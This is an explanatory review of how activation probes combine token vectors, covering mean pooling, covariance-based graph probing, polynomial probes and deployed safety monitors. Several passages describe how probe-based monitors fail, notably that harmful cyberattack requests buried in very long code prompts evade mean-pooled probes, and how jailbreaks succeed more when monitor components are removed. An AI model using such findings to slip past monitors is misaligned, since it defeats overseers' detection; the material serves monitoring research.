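Mean pooling discards the covariance of a text's token vectors. This matters in practice only if real texts have similar means but different covariances. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this happens in *text encoders*, models that turn a text into one vector so that, for example, a search engine can compare it with other texts. Many encoders produce this vector by averaging over tokens.

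### A collapse score for pairs of texts

Hara and colleagues give each pair of texts the score

collapse = (1 − d_μ) × d_Σ,

where d_μ is the distance between the two means and d_Σ is the distance between the two covariance matrices. The score is highest when the means coincide and the covariances are far apart.

They first divide each text's token vectors by the length of their mean vector, so that every mean has length 1. Then d_μ is a quarter of the squared distance between the two texts' means. For d_Σ they use a quarter of the *Bures–Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much one cloud of points has to change shape to match another. If both clouds stretch along the same axes, this distance is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations on each axis. Both d_μ and d_Σ lie between 0 and 1 as long as the tokens are not too spread out.

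Here are two invented texts with two tokens each, in a model with three units:

| Text | Token vectors | Mean | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 0 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, −1) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0, 0, 1 |

The means differ by 0.4 in the first unit and 0.8 in the second, so d_μ = (0.16 + 0.64)/4 = 0.2. The standard deviations differ by 1 in the second and third units, so d_Σ = (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The collapse score is (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4. If both texts had the same mean, the score would be 0.5.

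Hara and colleagues took 1,000 random texts from Wikipedia and scored all 499,500 possible pairs. They did this for four base models and for eight encoders built on them. The average scores were:

| Base model | Score | Encoders tuned from it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet 0.100 |
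| nomic-bert | 0.139 | nomic-embed 0.122 |

Tuning lowered the score in seven of eight cases, and almost none of BERT's collapse remains in GTE-base. One pair consists of a sentence about a Virginia Woolf novel and another about the family of a Canadian named Ghiz. In BERT, the two sentences' token vectors have similar means but different spreads, and the pair scores 0.618. In GTE-base, the means are clearly apart and the score is 0.024.

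The exception is all-MiniLM, which scored worse than its base model. It also scored worse on passages from MS MARCO, a collection of texts for testing search engines, as did nomic-embed (from 0.110 to 0.133). Hara and colleagues also scored 50,000 pairs, each made of a search query and a passage that doesn't answer it. Tuning lowered every encoder's score on these pairs, though all-MiniLM's fell only from 0.340 to 0.330.

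Models with lower collapse scores also tended to do better on MTEB, a benchmark of 41 text-embedding tasks. The rank correlation was −0.678 across only twelve models. Even if the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.9 to −0.2, and they come from just four families. Four of the twelve are base models not tuned to produce text embeddings. Tuning improves benchmark performance for many reasons, so the correlation could arise even if collapse had no effect on performance.

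### Why tuned encoders have little covariance to lose

Developers tune these encoders by *contrastive training*, which rewards a model for giving related texts similar pooled vectors and unrelated texts different ones. The training affects individual token vectors only through their average. Hara and colleagues suggest that this makes the token vectors within a text more similar, because the average represents a text more reliably when every token carries the features that distinguish that text from others.

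They measure this concentration by the *relative spread*, the average squared distance of the tokens from their mean, divided by the squared length of the mean. If both texts have a relative spread below ε, the collapse score is below ε/2. For example, suppose the tokens of a long text all have the same length and an average cosine similarity of 0.9 (1 would mean they all point the same way). The relative spread is then about 0.11, so two such texts can't score above 0.06, however much the shapes of their covariances differ.

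Hara and colleagues also analyse how a transformer layer could produce this concentration. Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from all tokens, which makes the tokens more alike. The layer then adds this average to the token's original vector, which restores some of the original spread. Their estimates indicated that attention reduces the spread in every layer of both BERT and GTE-base. The two models differed mainly in the later layers. By the last layer of GTE-base, the spread restored by the original vectors was close to zero relative to the length of the mean. They acknowledge that it is still unclear why contrastive training has this effect.

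The collapse score measures how much of the difference between two texts is lost in averaging, but not whether that difference indicates anything a researcher wants to detect. The score can be low even when the covariance is informative. Suppose the model adds 9 to the first unit of every token in both invented texts. The differences between tokens stay the same, and a linear or quadratic probe can compensate for the shift. But the means are now about ten times as long, so the relative spread falls to about 0.01 and the collapse score falls from 0.4 to about 0.005. The score can also be high when there is no useful signal. For example, two unrelated texts may differ in covariance only because one is longer or contains more punctuation.

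### Generative models have no reason to concentrate their tokens

The result for tuned encoders does not carry over to the generative language models that safety researchers usually probe. A generative model uses the vector at each token to predict the next token, and different positions usually need different predictions. Drawing the vectors together would make these predictions harder, and the model's training does not depend on the average over a text. Hara and colleagues limit their conclusions to text embeddings and did not test generative models.

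Hara and colleagues' base models are the nearest comparison, since they had no contrastive tuning either. But their scores range from 0.117 to 0.396, so a model without such tuning does not necessarily score high. The base models are also small, with at most 137 million parameters, and Hara and colleagues scored the output of the last layer, whereas many probes read a middle layer. The collapse score would be easy to measure in a generative model, but showing whether the loss matters would still require a labelled property, which comparisons of probes provide.

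### Other ways to combine tokens

A probe can read only the last token, use the highest-scoring token, or learn how much weight to give each token. The last of these is an *attention probe*. It has two lists of weights, q and v, and computes

score = Σ aⱼ (v · xⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · xₖ).

The weights v measure the property at each token, and q determines how much each token counts. If q is zero, all tokens count equally, which is mean pooling. In the earlier example of dilution, one token in a thousand scored 10 higher than the rest, which raised the average by only 0.01. If q · x is also 7 higher at that token, the token receives about half the total weight and raises the score by about 5.2.

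*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of combining information across tokens. The probes use Llama-3.3-70B's activations to predict whether a conversation could have serious consequences, as medical or investment advice can. Attention performed best overall, but its advantage over mean pooling was small, and with little training data mean pooling was best. Using only the last token consistently worked poorly. Taking the maximum worked nearly as well as the best methods on one set of medical conversations, perhaps because specific words there reveal the stakes. McKenzie and colleagues had removed training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label from a few telltale words, which may have favoured probes that use the whole text.

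Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested attention probes on two small Gemma models in 2025, and the results depended on the datasets. On a collection that included news articles, product reviews, banking questions and jailbreak prompts, mean pooling generally did better than the last token. A probe with eight sets of attention weights, called heads, mostly did better than mean pooling, while results with one head were mixed. On a second collection, Neurons in a Haystack, the last token did better than the mean. One attention head was enough to improve on mean pooling there, but even eight were not clearly better than the last token. An attention probe can imitate a last-token probe by putting all its weight on the final position, so its failure to do at least as well suggests that these probes were hard to train.

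The training method can also make the gain from attention look larger than it is. EleutherAI's eight-head probe always beat mean pooling when the same optimiser trained both, but only usually beat it when the mean probe had a better-suited optimiser. Kramár and colleagues compared probes on twelve public datasets and found a median AUROC of 0.975 for attention and 0.814 for their own linear probe, but logistic regression from earlier work had reached 0.944 on the same data. They attribute their linear probe's weakness to training settings they had chosen for much larger probes. Their attention probe also passes each token through a small nonlinear network first, so the remaining gap of 0.03 does not isolate the effect of how the probe combines tokens.

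Several other comparisons from 2026 differ on which method is best. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a difference-in-means probe had an average AUROC of 0.952 over 20 domains when it read the last token. This fell to 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. Averaging over only the model's response tokens gave 0.932, so about four fifths of the loss from averaging came from including tokens outside the response. Replacing the average over training examples with a median or a trimmed mean made almost no difference.

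Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem in data for detecting high-stakes prompts. They excluded formatting markers that are identical in every prompt because these made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and diluted the average. They found no single best way to combine tokens across deception, high stakes and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also reports no single best method for sentences about companies. The last token was best for environmental topics, and each unit's maximum over the tokens was best for social issues and corporate governance.

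Learned attention also did worse than a plain average on both datasets of harmful responses in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). One possible reason is that if evidence for the less common class is rare, learning which tokens contain it does little to reduce the training loss. But attention still did worse after the researchers reduced the class imbalance. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), taking the maximum over tokens was worse than reading the last token in every case. However, the researchers had chosen the probe's direction using last tokens only, and they caution that a direction fitted to all tokens might do better.

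A last-token probe can use information from earlier tokens because the model's attention has already copied it into the last one. When such a probe beats mean pooling, the model may have combined the tokens in a more useful way than an average does. Some text encoders are built to combine tokens into a special token's vector, which summarises the whole text. *LMK > CLS* (2026) reports that this summary consistently beats mean pooling on short texts, while mean pooling extends well to texts longer than those in training.

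### Long prompts in deployed monitors

Google and Anthropic have compared such methods for monitors that watch user traffic, where a harmful request can make up a tiny part of a long conversation. Kramár and colleagues hid requests for help with cyberattacks before, after or inside large amounts of ordinary computer code. Their harmless long prompts, made in a similar way, averaged more than 900,000 tokens. All probes in this table except the last learned only from shorter prompts:

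| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The methods perform similarly on short attacks but very differently on long ones. A request that takes up 300 of 900,000 tokens gets 1/3,000 of the weight in the average. Attention has a similar problem, because hundreds of thousands of tokens with small weights can together outweigh a few with large ones. Training on long prompts largely solved this but cost 22 times as much, so Kramár and colleagues chose the probe with 10-token windows. The 99.1% may also partly reflect the decision threshold, which they set without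 any long prompts.

Taking the maximum token score instead causes false alarms on long texts. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe normally, then replaced its weighted average with the maximum. The probe missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. A longer text has more harmless tokens that could score highly by chance. For example, if the scores of harmless tokens were independent and followed a standard normal distribution, a probe that flags any text with a token scoring above 4 would flag about 3% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens and practically all of those with a million.

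Anthropic's probes also average over short stretches of tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while the model is still writing them. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one accidental high score wouldn't stop a harmless answer. During training, they gave more weight to the positions where the probe was most confident of harm.

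This weighting solves a problem with labels that describe a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless sentences, but only one turns harmful later. If all positions count equally, training pushes the predicted probability of harm towards 50% for the shared sentences. With the weighting, the probe can give those sentences a low score with almost no penalty. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, more attacks succeeded when Cunningham and colleagues left out either the short averages or the weighting, and the most succeeded when they left out both. They did not test an average over the whole conversation, so their result supports using short averages rather than none, but does not measure how much long averages lose.

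### Diluted signals and lost covariance

A probe that beats mean pooling by picking out a few tokens may have found a signal that averaging diluted, rather than one in the covariance. With a diluted signal, the class means still differ, but by too little to stand out, whereas in a pure covariance code they are equal.

Suppose again that token scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and that in positive texts one of the 1,000 tokens scores 10 higher. This raises the average by 0.01, but the standard deviation of the averages is about 0.03, so a threshold on the average classifies only 56% of texts correctly. A threshold on the maximum classifies almost all of them correctly. The signal is still a rate code at a single token, so a linear probe applied to that token could read it.

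Attention and maximum pooling can also read covariance, which makes their gains ambiguous. In the earlier example, a text with the token vectors 110 and 001 has the same mean as a text with 101 and 010. If a probe adds the first two units at each token, the maximum is 2 for the first text and 1 for the second. An attention probe can look for the token where the second unit is active and read the first unit there, which gives 1 and 0. More generally, when q is small, the attention score is approximately

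v · μ + qᵀΣv,

where μ is the mean of the text's token vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. An attention probe with nearly equal weights is therefore a mean-pooled linear probe plus a covariance term.

Some experiments suggest that averaging dilutes a signal carried by a few tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained their moving-average probe as an ordinary mean-pooled probe, then changed only how it combines the scores. The averages of attacks and harmless prompts therefore differ along the probe's direction, so its success on long prompts points to dilution. In EleutherAI's tests on short biographies, a single-head probe attended to gender-related words, which also suggests a signal in a few tokens. Dilution is a harder explanation for the gains from additional heads, because the weights generally became more even as the number of heads grew. None of these comparisons separates the two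 explanations by measuring how much the covariance term contributes.

A few unusual tokens can also be mistaken for a covariance code. The single token that scores 10 higher raises the variance of the scores within its text from 1 to about 1.1. A threshold on this variance classifies about 86% of texts correctly, compared with 56% for a threshold on the average. If a probe that uses correlations between units beats a mean-pooled one, researchers should therefore check whether the advantage remains after removing the most extreme tokens.

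## Probes trained on correlations between units

A probe can show whether the structure that averaging removes predicts anything, which a collapse score cannot. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* by predicting the same property of a text separately from activations and from correlations between units. They call the second method *graph probing*, because they treat the units of a layer as the nodes of a network and the correlations as its connections. On their main task, correlations explained about twice as much of the variation between texts as activations did. But the two inputs differ in several ways besides co-activation, some of which might account for part of the gap.

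### From a text to a matrix of correlations

The idea comes from brain imaging, where researchers correlate the activity of different regions over time to find out which regions work together. In a language model, tokens take the place of moments in time. The method has three steps:

1. The model reads a text, and the researchers record one layer's activation vector at every token. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 768 units per layer, so a text of 500 tokens gives 768 series of 500 values each.
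2. For every pair of units, they calculate the correlation between the two series, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The results form a matrix of 768 × 768 entries.
3. They write the entries as one long list and train a probe to predict a property of the text from it. The probe is either linear or a small MLP with 32 hidden units.

Suppose a text has four tokens. Unit 1 takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4, unit 2 takes 10, 30, 50, 70, and unit 3 takes 4, 3, 2, 1. Units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 1, because they rise together, and units 1 and 3 have a correlation of −1. Unit 2's higher mean and wider spread don't affect these correlations. A correlation matrix therefore leaves out each unit's mean, which is what a mean-pooled vector contains, and its variance.

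Let zₖ be the activation vector at token k after subtracting each unit's average over the text and dividing by its standard deviation. A linear probe on the correlations then computes

score = (1/t) Σ zₖᵀWzₖ,

where t is the number of tokens and W contains the probe's weights. This is a quadratic probe that multiplies at each token before it averages over the text, so it preserves co-activation.

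Zheng and colleagues describe the correlations as temporal, but the order of the activation vectors has no effect on them. Shuffling the vectors in the example the same way for all three units leaves every correlation unchanged. To use the order directly, a probe would need correlations between one unit and a delayed copy of another, like those the covariance perceptron learns to use.

Dividing by standard deviations also makes the method depend on the choice of coordinate axes. An affine change of coordinates turns any linear probe on covariances into another such probe, as Lee and Kondor's criterion requires. This is not true of probes on correlations between individual units, because rotating the axes changes each unit's standard deviation.

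### Predicting perplexity

The main task is to predict *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If a model gives every actual next token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. Zheng and colleagues sampled about 10,000 web texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens per model. They discarded the 1% of texts with the highest perplexity and the 1% with the lowest, trained the probes on 80% of the rest and tested them on the other 20%. The table shows the share of the variance in perplexity that each probe explained on the test texts, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

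| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, MLP | Correlations, linear | Correlations, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The results are very similar across the three models, which come from different developers. The paper's headline improvement of 130.4% is the relative increase from 0.39 to 0.91 for GPT-2. An MLP on the activations did no better than a linear probe, so adding a little nonlinearity did not close the gap.

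Correlations from every layer predicted perplexity to some extent, and those from the middle layers predicted it best. The result also held in larger models, up to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. A layer of that model has 5,120 units, so its correlation matrix has more than 26 million entries. For the larger models, the researchers therefore kept only the strongest correlations. The best probe trained on these still explained more than 91% of the variance.

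### What the activation probes read

The size of the gap is hard to interpret without knowing which activations the competing probe reads. Zheng and colleagues used the average activation over the text for the tests on dates and places, and the last token's activation for a test of truthfulness. They don't specify which they used for perplexity.

If the perplexity probe used the vector at the last token, it was a weak baseline, and the gap would not be evidence about mean pooling. Perplexity depends on how well the model predicted several hundred tokens, but the vector at the last token mainly helps predict the next one.

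The average activation would be a much stronger baseline, because the logarithm of perplexity is itself the average of the model's loss at each token. If a linear score could predict the loss at each token, the same weights applied to the average activation would predict the average loss. If the low result came from that baseline, it would suggest that the loss is hard to read linearly from single tokens, and that the correlations contain information about it that is not accessible from the average.

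The training procedure could also have disadvantaged the activation probes. Zheng and colleagues trained graph probes with a small learning rate, 0.00001, and don't give separate settings for the activation probes. Kramár and colleagues found that settings chosen for large probes had badly weakened their own linear baseline. Linear regression has an exact solution that needs no learning rate, so this would be easy to check.

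Another weakness affects all the probes. Training stopped when a probe had not improved for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), but the training and test texts make up the whole dataset, so no separate texts were left for deciding when to stop. If the researchers used the test texts for this, all the results are slightly too high. But with about 2,000 test texts per model, this could not raise a result from 0.40 to 0.85.

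### Input size and sparse correlations

A linear probe on GPT-2's activations has 768 inputs, whereas one on the flattened correlation matrix has 589,824. Because the matrix is symmetric and its diagonal always equals 1, it contains only 294,528 distinct correlations, which is still about 35 for each of the 8,308 training texts. The matrix probe's accuracy on new texts rules out mere memorisation, but its extra inputs give it many more ways to approximate a complicated relation.

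An earlier version of the paper, which Zheng and colleagues first posted in June 2025, contains evidence that the number of trained weights is not the main reason for the gap. There they used a *graph neural network*, a probe that learns a few numbers for each unit and combines them across units according to the correlations, so it does not need a separate weight for each pair. With four numbers per unit and the strongest 10% of the correlations, it explained 70% of the variance for GPT-2. Such a probe needs only about 3,100 weights, roughly four times as many as the linear activation probe.

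But it still had access to about 59,000 matrix entries. A fairer comparison would give the activation probe an equally large input that contains no information about co-activation. For example, multiplying every pair of entries in the mean-pooled vector produces another matrix of 589,824 numbers. If a probe on this matrix also stayed near 0.40, the size of the input could not explain the gap. Zheng and colleagues don't report this control or a probe that receives both activations and correlations, which would show how much each adds to the other.

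Zheng and colleagues tested how many correlations a probe needs. Removing the weakest 90% barely affected the result. The strongest 1%, or about 5,900 matrix entries for GPT-2, still explained more than 60% of the variance, which is more than activations did. They conclude that most of the predictive signal is in a small number of strong connections.

Keeping only the strongest correlations reduces the computation required, but it doesn't identify a small, fixed set of informative pairs. If the researchers choose the strongest 1% separately for each text, the remaining pairs differ between texts, and a probe can learn from which pairs are missing. A few extreme tokens are also more likely to produce strong correlations than weak ones.

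### Length, extreme tokens and repetition

Correlations and perplexity could both depend on a simpler property of the text, such as its length. The texts varied in length by a factor of four and averaged about 680 tokens for GPT-2. Models usually predict later tokens better because they have more context, so longer texts tend to have lower perplexity.

Text length also affects correlations. Suppose two units drift steadily with position in the text, and each also varies independently from token to token with a variance of 1. If the variance of the drift is 0.1 over 256 tokens, it is 1.6 over 1,024. The correlation between the units then rises from 0.09 to 0.62, and a linear probe can use this to estimate the length.

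Short texts also have larger chance correlations. For unrelated units with independent values, the measured correlation is typically off by about 0.06 with 256 tokens and 0.03 with 1,024. These errors are equally often positive and negative, so a linear probe can't use them to estimate length, but an MLP could. To measure this effect, researchers could shuffle each unit's values separately across the tokens of a text. This keeps every unit's average and variance, and removes all co-activation except chance correlations.

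Text length would explain the gap only if it were easier to read from the correlations than from the activations. In the drift example, the average activation also rises with length, so an activation probe could use length too. Cutting every text to the same number of tokens would show whether length explains the gap, but the paper reports no such test.

Extreme activations at the first token can also distort correlations. In many language models, a few units take very large values there, whatever the text. Suppose two units reach 100 at the first token and otherwise vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.91 over 1,024 tokens and about 0.975 over 256, where the first token makes up a larger share of the sample.

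The first token can also make information carried in variance show up in correlations. If the standard deviation of activations on the other tokens doubles while the first token's extreme value stays the same, the correlation over 1,024 tokens falls from 0.91 to 0.71. A probe trained on correlations could therefore detect changes in the variance of single units, even though calculating correlations appears to remove them. Recalculating the correlations without the first few tokens would show how much this matters.

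Repetition is probably a more important link. A web page that keeps repeating the same phrases is easy to predict. Its activation vectors are also similar wherever a phrase recurs, which affects the correlations much as a shorter text would. The joint activity of the units does contain this information, but researchers could get it from the text without looking inside the model.

One result from the earlier version of the paper supports such an explanation. Zheng and colleagues probed two Pythia models at different stages of training and found that correlations predicted perplexity to a meaningful degree after only eight training steps, when average perplexity was still 43,000 for the smaller model and 29,000 for the larger one, compared with 21 and 14 at the end. A model that gives all tokens the same probability has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 50,000 for Pythia.

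The researchers suggest that models may first form informative correlations and then build on them to predict text. But even a nearly untrained network gives different words different activation vectors, so its correlations partly reflect which words a text contains. After eight training steps, the model has probably learned little more than that some tokens are common, so its perplexity also depends on which words the text contains. Researchers could test this explanation by predicting perplexity from word counts, or from correlations in a network before any training.

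### Dates, places, subjects and true answers

Perplexity is a convenient target for testing probes, but nobody needs a probe to measure it, because the model's own output already reveals it. Zheng and colleagues also predicted when an artwork came out and the longitude and latitude of places around the world. The activation probes in this test read the average over the text:

| Property | Model | Activations, linear | Activations, MLP | Correlations, linear | Correlations, MLP |
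|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | GPT-2 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Date | Pythia-160M | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Date | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Place | GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Place | Pythia-160M | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Place | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

These results bear more directly on mean pooling than the perplexity results do, because the baseline here is known. Correlations have a smaller but consistent advantage when both probes are linear or both are MLPs. But for places in GPT-2, an MLP on the average activation did as well as a linear probe on the correlations, so at least part of the difference may come from nonlinearity alone.

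The datasets come from earlier work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who used the activation at the last token of each name instead of an average over its tokens. Averaging over "New Delhi" dilutes the vector for "Delhi" with the vector for "New", which contains little about India. A last-token baseline would show whether correlations add any information beyond what the last token's activation already contains.

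Correlations also mean something different in very short texts. With two tokens, every unit either rises or falls, so the correlation between any two units is exactly 1 or −1, and the matrix records only which units change in the same direction. The matrix is a nonlinear function of the two activation vectors and is not evidence of a stable relation between units. If the texts about artworks and places are little more than names, much of the advantage could come from this nonlinear transformation.

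Another test ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on questions from ten academic subjects. A linear probe identified the subject from correlations more accurately than from activations, by 9.39% on average and by up to 28.16% for a single subject. The subjects' average correlation matrices were nonetheless very similar. Every pair had a correlation above 0.9, and mathematics, physics and engineering were above 0.98 with one another. Law was further from all three. Most of the matrix therefore describes the model's general activity, and the subject changes it only slightly. Single words such as "velocity" or "plaintiff" often reveal the subject, so a well-trained activation probe should already identify it well.

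Zheng and colleagues tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used a linear probe to distinguish true from false answers by the correlations between units, and they present the method as a possible way to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. The activation probe they compared it with read only the last token, so its performance doesn't show what averaging loses. True and false answers may also differ in length or style, so this test too needs a control for surface features.

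### Variances alone, and a precedent from images

The simplest missing control is a probe trained only on the variance of each unit over the text. For GPT-2 it would have 768 inputs, the same number as the activation probe, so the two would not differ in size. If it predicted perplexity as well as the probe trained on the full matrix, averages would still be missing information, but that information would be in how much single units fluctuate, and there would be little reason to calculate hundreds of thousands of correlations.

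Research on images shows why this control matters. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, passed a photograph of a texture, such as pebbles, through a network trained to recognise objects. At each position in the image, a layer of such a network measures many features, such as edges or patterns of colour. The researchers multiplied the values of every pair of features at each position and added up the products over all positions:

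Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ FᵢₖFⱼₖ,

where Fᵢₖ is the value of feature i at position k. They then started with an image of random noise and gradually changed its pixels until its products matched those of the photograph in several layers. The result was a new image with a different arrangement of pebbles but a very similar texture.

The sums preserve which features occur together but not where in the image, much as graph probing discards the order of the activation vectors. Gatys and colleagues found that a linear classifier could recognise objects from these sums almost as well as the original network could, so they can hold a great deal of useful information without recording position.

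However, they did not subtract the means before multiplying. Each sum of products, divided by the number of positions, equals the covariance of the two features plus the product of their means. A successful synthesis therefore shows that means and covariances together are enough for many textures, but not that covariances are necessary.

Later researchers found that *style transfer*, a related technique that repaints a photograph in the style of a painting, can work with much simpler statistics. In *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) obtained comparable results by matching only the mean and standard deviation of each feature. Huang and Belongie (2017) built a fast method on the same two statistics. For a layer with 512 features, this means using 1,024 means and standard deviations instead of 131,328 distinct squares and products. The comparison shows that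 products can work well even when relations between different features contribute little, although style in a picture is not the same as perplexity in a text.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model divides an image into patches, turns them into vectors and processes these together with the text tokens, so researchers can calculate correlations between units across both. Zheng and colleagues did this with two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes, where the probe had to count the objects in an image. Probes trained on correlations did better than probes trained on activations in both models. But the correlation probes were graph neural networks and the activation probes were linear, so they differed in type as well as input.

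He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, extended the method to more models and tasks. They compared a linear probe with a graph neural network, but this time both read correlations. Their results therefore show how much correlations can predict and which kind of probe predicts it better, but not whether activations would do just as well. The table gives the accuracy of the linear probe followed by that of the graph neural network:

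| Task | InternVL3-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDIUC: recognise one of six sports | 88.4%, 96.5% | 94.3%, 97.6% | 97.1%, 95.4% |
| CLEVR: count objects | 98.0%, 99.3% | 92.0%, 96.3% | 60.2%, 67.9% |
| MMMU | 29.3%, 32.1% | 29.3%, 33.6% | 31.4%, 27.9% |
| MMMU-Pro | 30.9%, 35.9% | 28.6%, 31.8% | 29.1%, 31.4% |
| BLINK | 54.9%, 59.2% | 54.4%, 56.5% | 64.7%, 59.2% |
| EMMA | 34.3%, 38.0% | 32.9%, 34.3% | 30.7%, 32.9% |

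Correlations were highly informative about sports and usually about the number of objects. When the researchers treated counting as a regression problem, correlations explained 88% to 99.9% of the variance in the counts. Accuracy changed little when they kept between 1% and 20% of the correlations. The graph neural network did better in 15 of the 18 comparisons in the table and worse in the other three, all in LLaVA.

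These two successes don't require a combinatorial code. A baseball field and an ocean wave probably produce different average activations, and images with more objects have more patches that contain something other than background. A mean-pooled probe might therefore perform just as well.

The other four benchmarks are much harder. MMMU, MMMU-Pro and EMMA test knowledge and reasoning about images, and BLINK tests visual perception. Accuracy on the first three was between 28% and 38%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common answers. He, Zhuo and colleagues suggest that correlations are most informative when the answer corresponds closely to something in the image. Alternatively, these fairly small models may often lack the answer, in which case no probe could find it. An activation baseline would help show whether the method failed or the model lacked the information.

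Even the small improvements over guessing are uncertain, because the researchers report each probe's best test accuracy from any training epoch. On a 200-question test with four options per question, the accuracy of a probe that guesses has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the best of many epochs can exceed 30% by luck. This matters much less for the sports and counting tasks, where accuracy was mostly above 90%.

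The paper also contains the only explicit control for text length in this line of work. The researchers trained probes to distinguish faithful from hallucinated answers on 2,110 questions from MHaluBench, half with each kind of answer. A graph neural network on the correlations reached 79% in InternVL3-1B and 91% in the other two models. A classifier given only the number of tokens reached 50%, 63% and 64%. Length is therefore somewhat informative, but far less so than the correlations. The 50% may understate how informative length is, because all three models had the same questions and answers and that classifier may have failed to train.

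A second text-only baseline averaged *word2vec* embeddings, which are fixed vectors for individual words, and reached about 65% in each case. Neither baseline used the image, which is often needed to judge whether an answer is faithful. The correlations came from a model that had processed both the image and the text, so some of their advantage must come from the image and the model's processing of it. The average activation from the same layer would have reflected these too.

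## Probes trained on products of activations

A graph probe receives different information from an ordinary probe, and its input is much larger. A cleaner test trains a linear probe and a polynomial probe on the same activation vectors and labels, so that they differ only in whether they use products of activations. The gain from products then ranges from almost nothing to the entire signal, depending mainly on how the label relates to the properties that the network already represents linearly.

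### How a polynomial probe stays small

A layer of Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, has 5,376 units, so a full quadratic probe would need a weight for each of about 14.5 million squares and products. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, avoid this by squaring weighted sums. One squared sum contains the products of all its units. For example, (2z₁ + 3z₂)² = 4z₁² + 12z₁z₂ + 9z₂². Their second-degree term adds up 64 such squares:

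λ₁(u₁ · z)² + λ₂(u₂ · z)² + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄ · z)²,

where z is the activation vector, each u is a list of 5,376 weights, and each λ is a number that can be negative. This takes 344,128 weights, about one forty-second of the full number. In return, the probe can no longer choose the weight of each product independently. The number of squared sums is the *rank* of the term, and a term of rank 64 responds to only 64 directions in activation space.

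The probe adds cubes, fourth powers and fifth powers of weighted sums in the same way, which brings it to about 1.4 million weights. A full fifth-degree polynomial would have more than 30 quadrillion. Oldfield and colleagues call their probes *truncated polynomial classifiers* because a monitor can stop after any degree. They train the terms in order of degree, starting with an ordinary linear probe, and freeze each term's weights before training the next. A monitor can therefore score every prompt with the linear part and compute the higher terms only when the linear score is uncertain. On Gemma, this often worked about as well as computing every term for every prompt, and it used only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

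### Harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues tested these probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labeled harmful or harmless. It has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to get past safety measures. The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts as percentages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags).

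| Model | Linear | Fifth-degree polynomial | MLP of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 88.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 85.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 87.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 83.77 |

The polynomial probe scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. The same probes scored between 95 and 98 on prompts held out from the training set, and each scored roughly ten points lower on the separate test set. The change of prompts therefore affected scores far more than the degree of the probe did.

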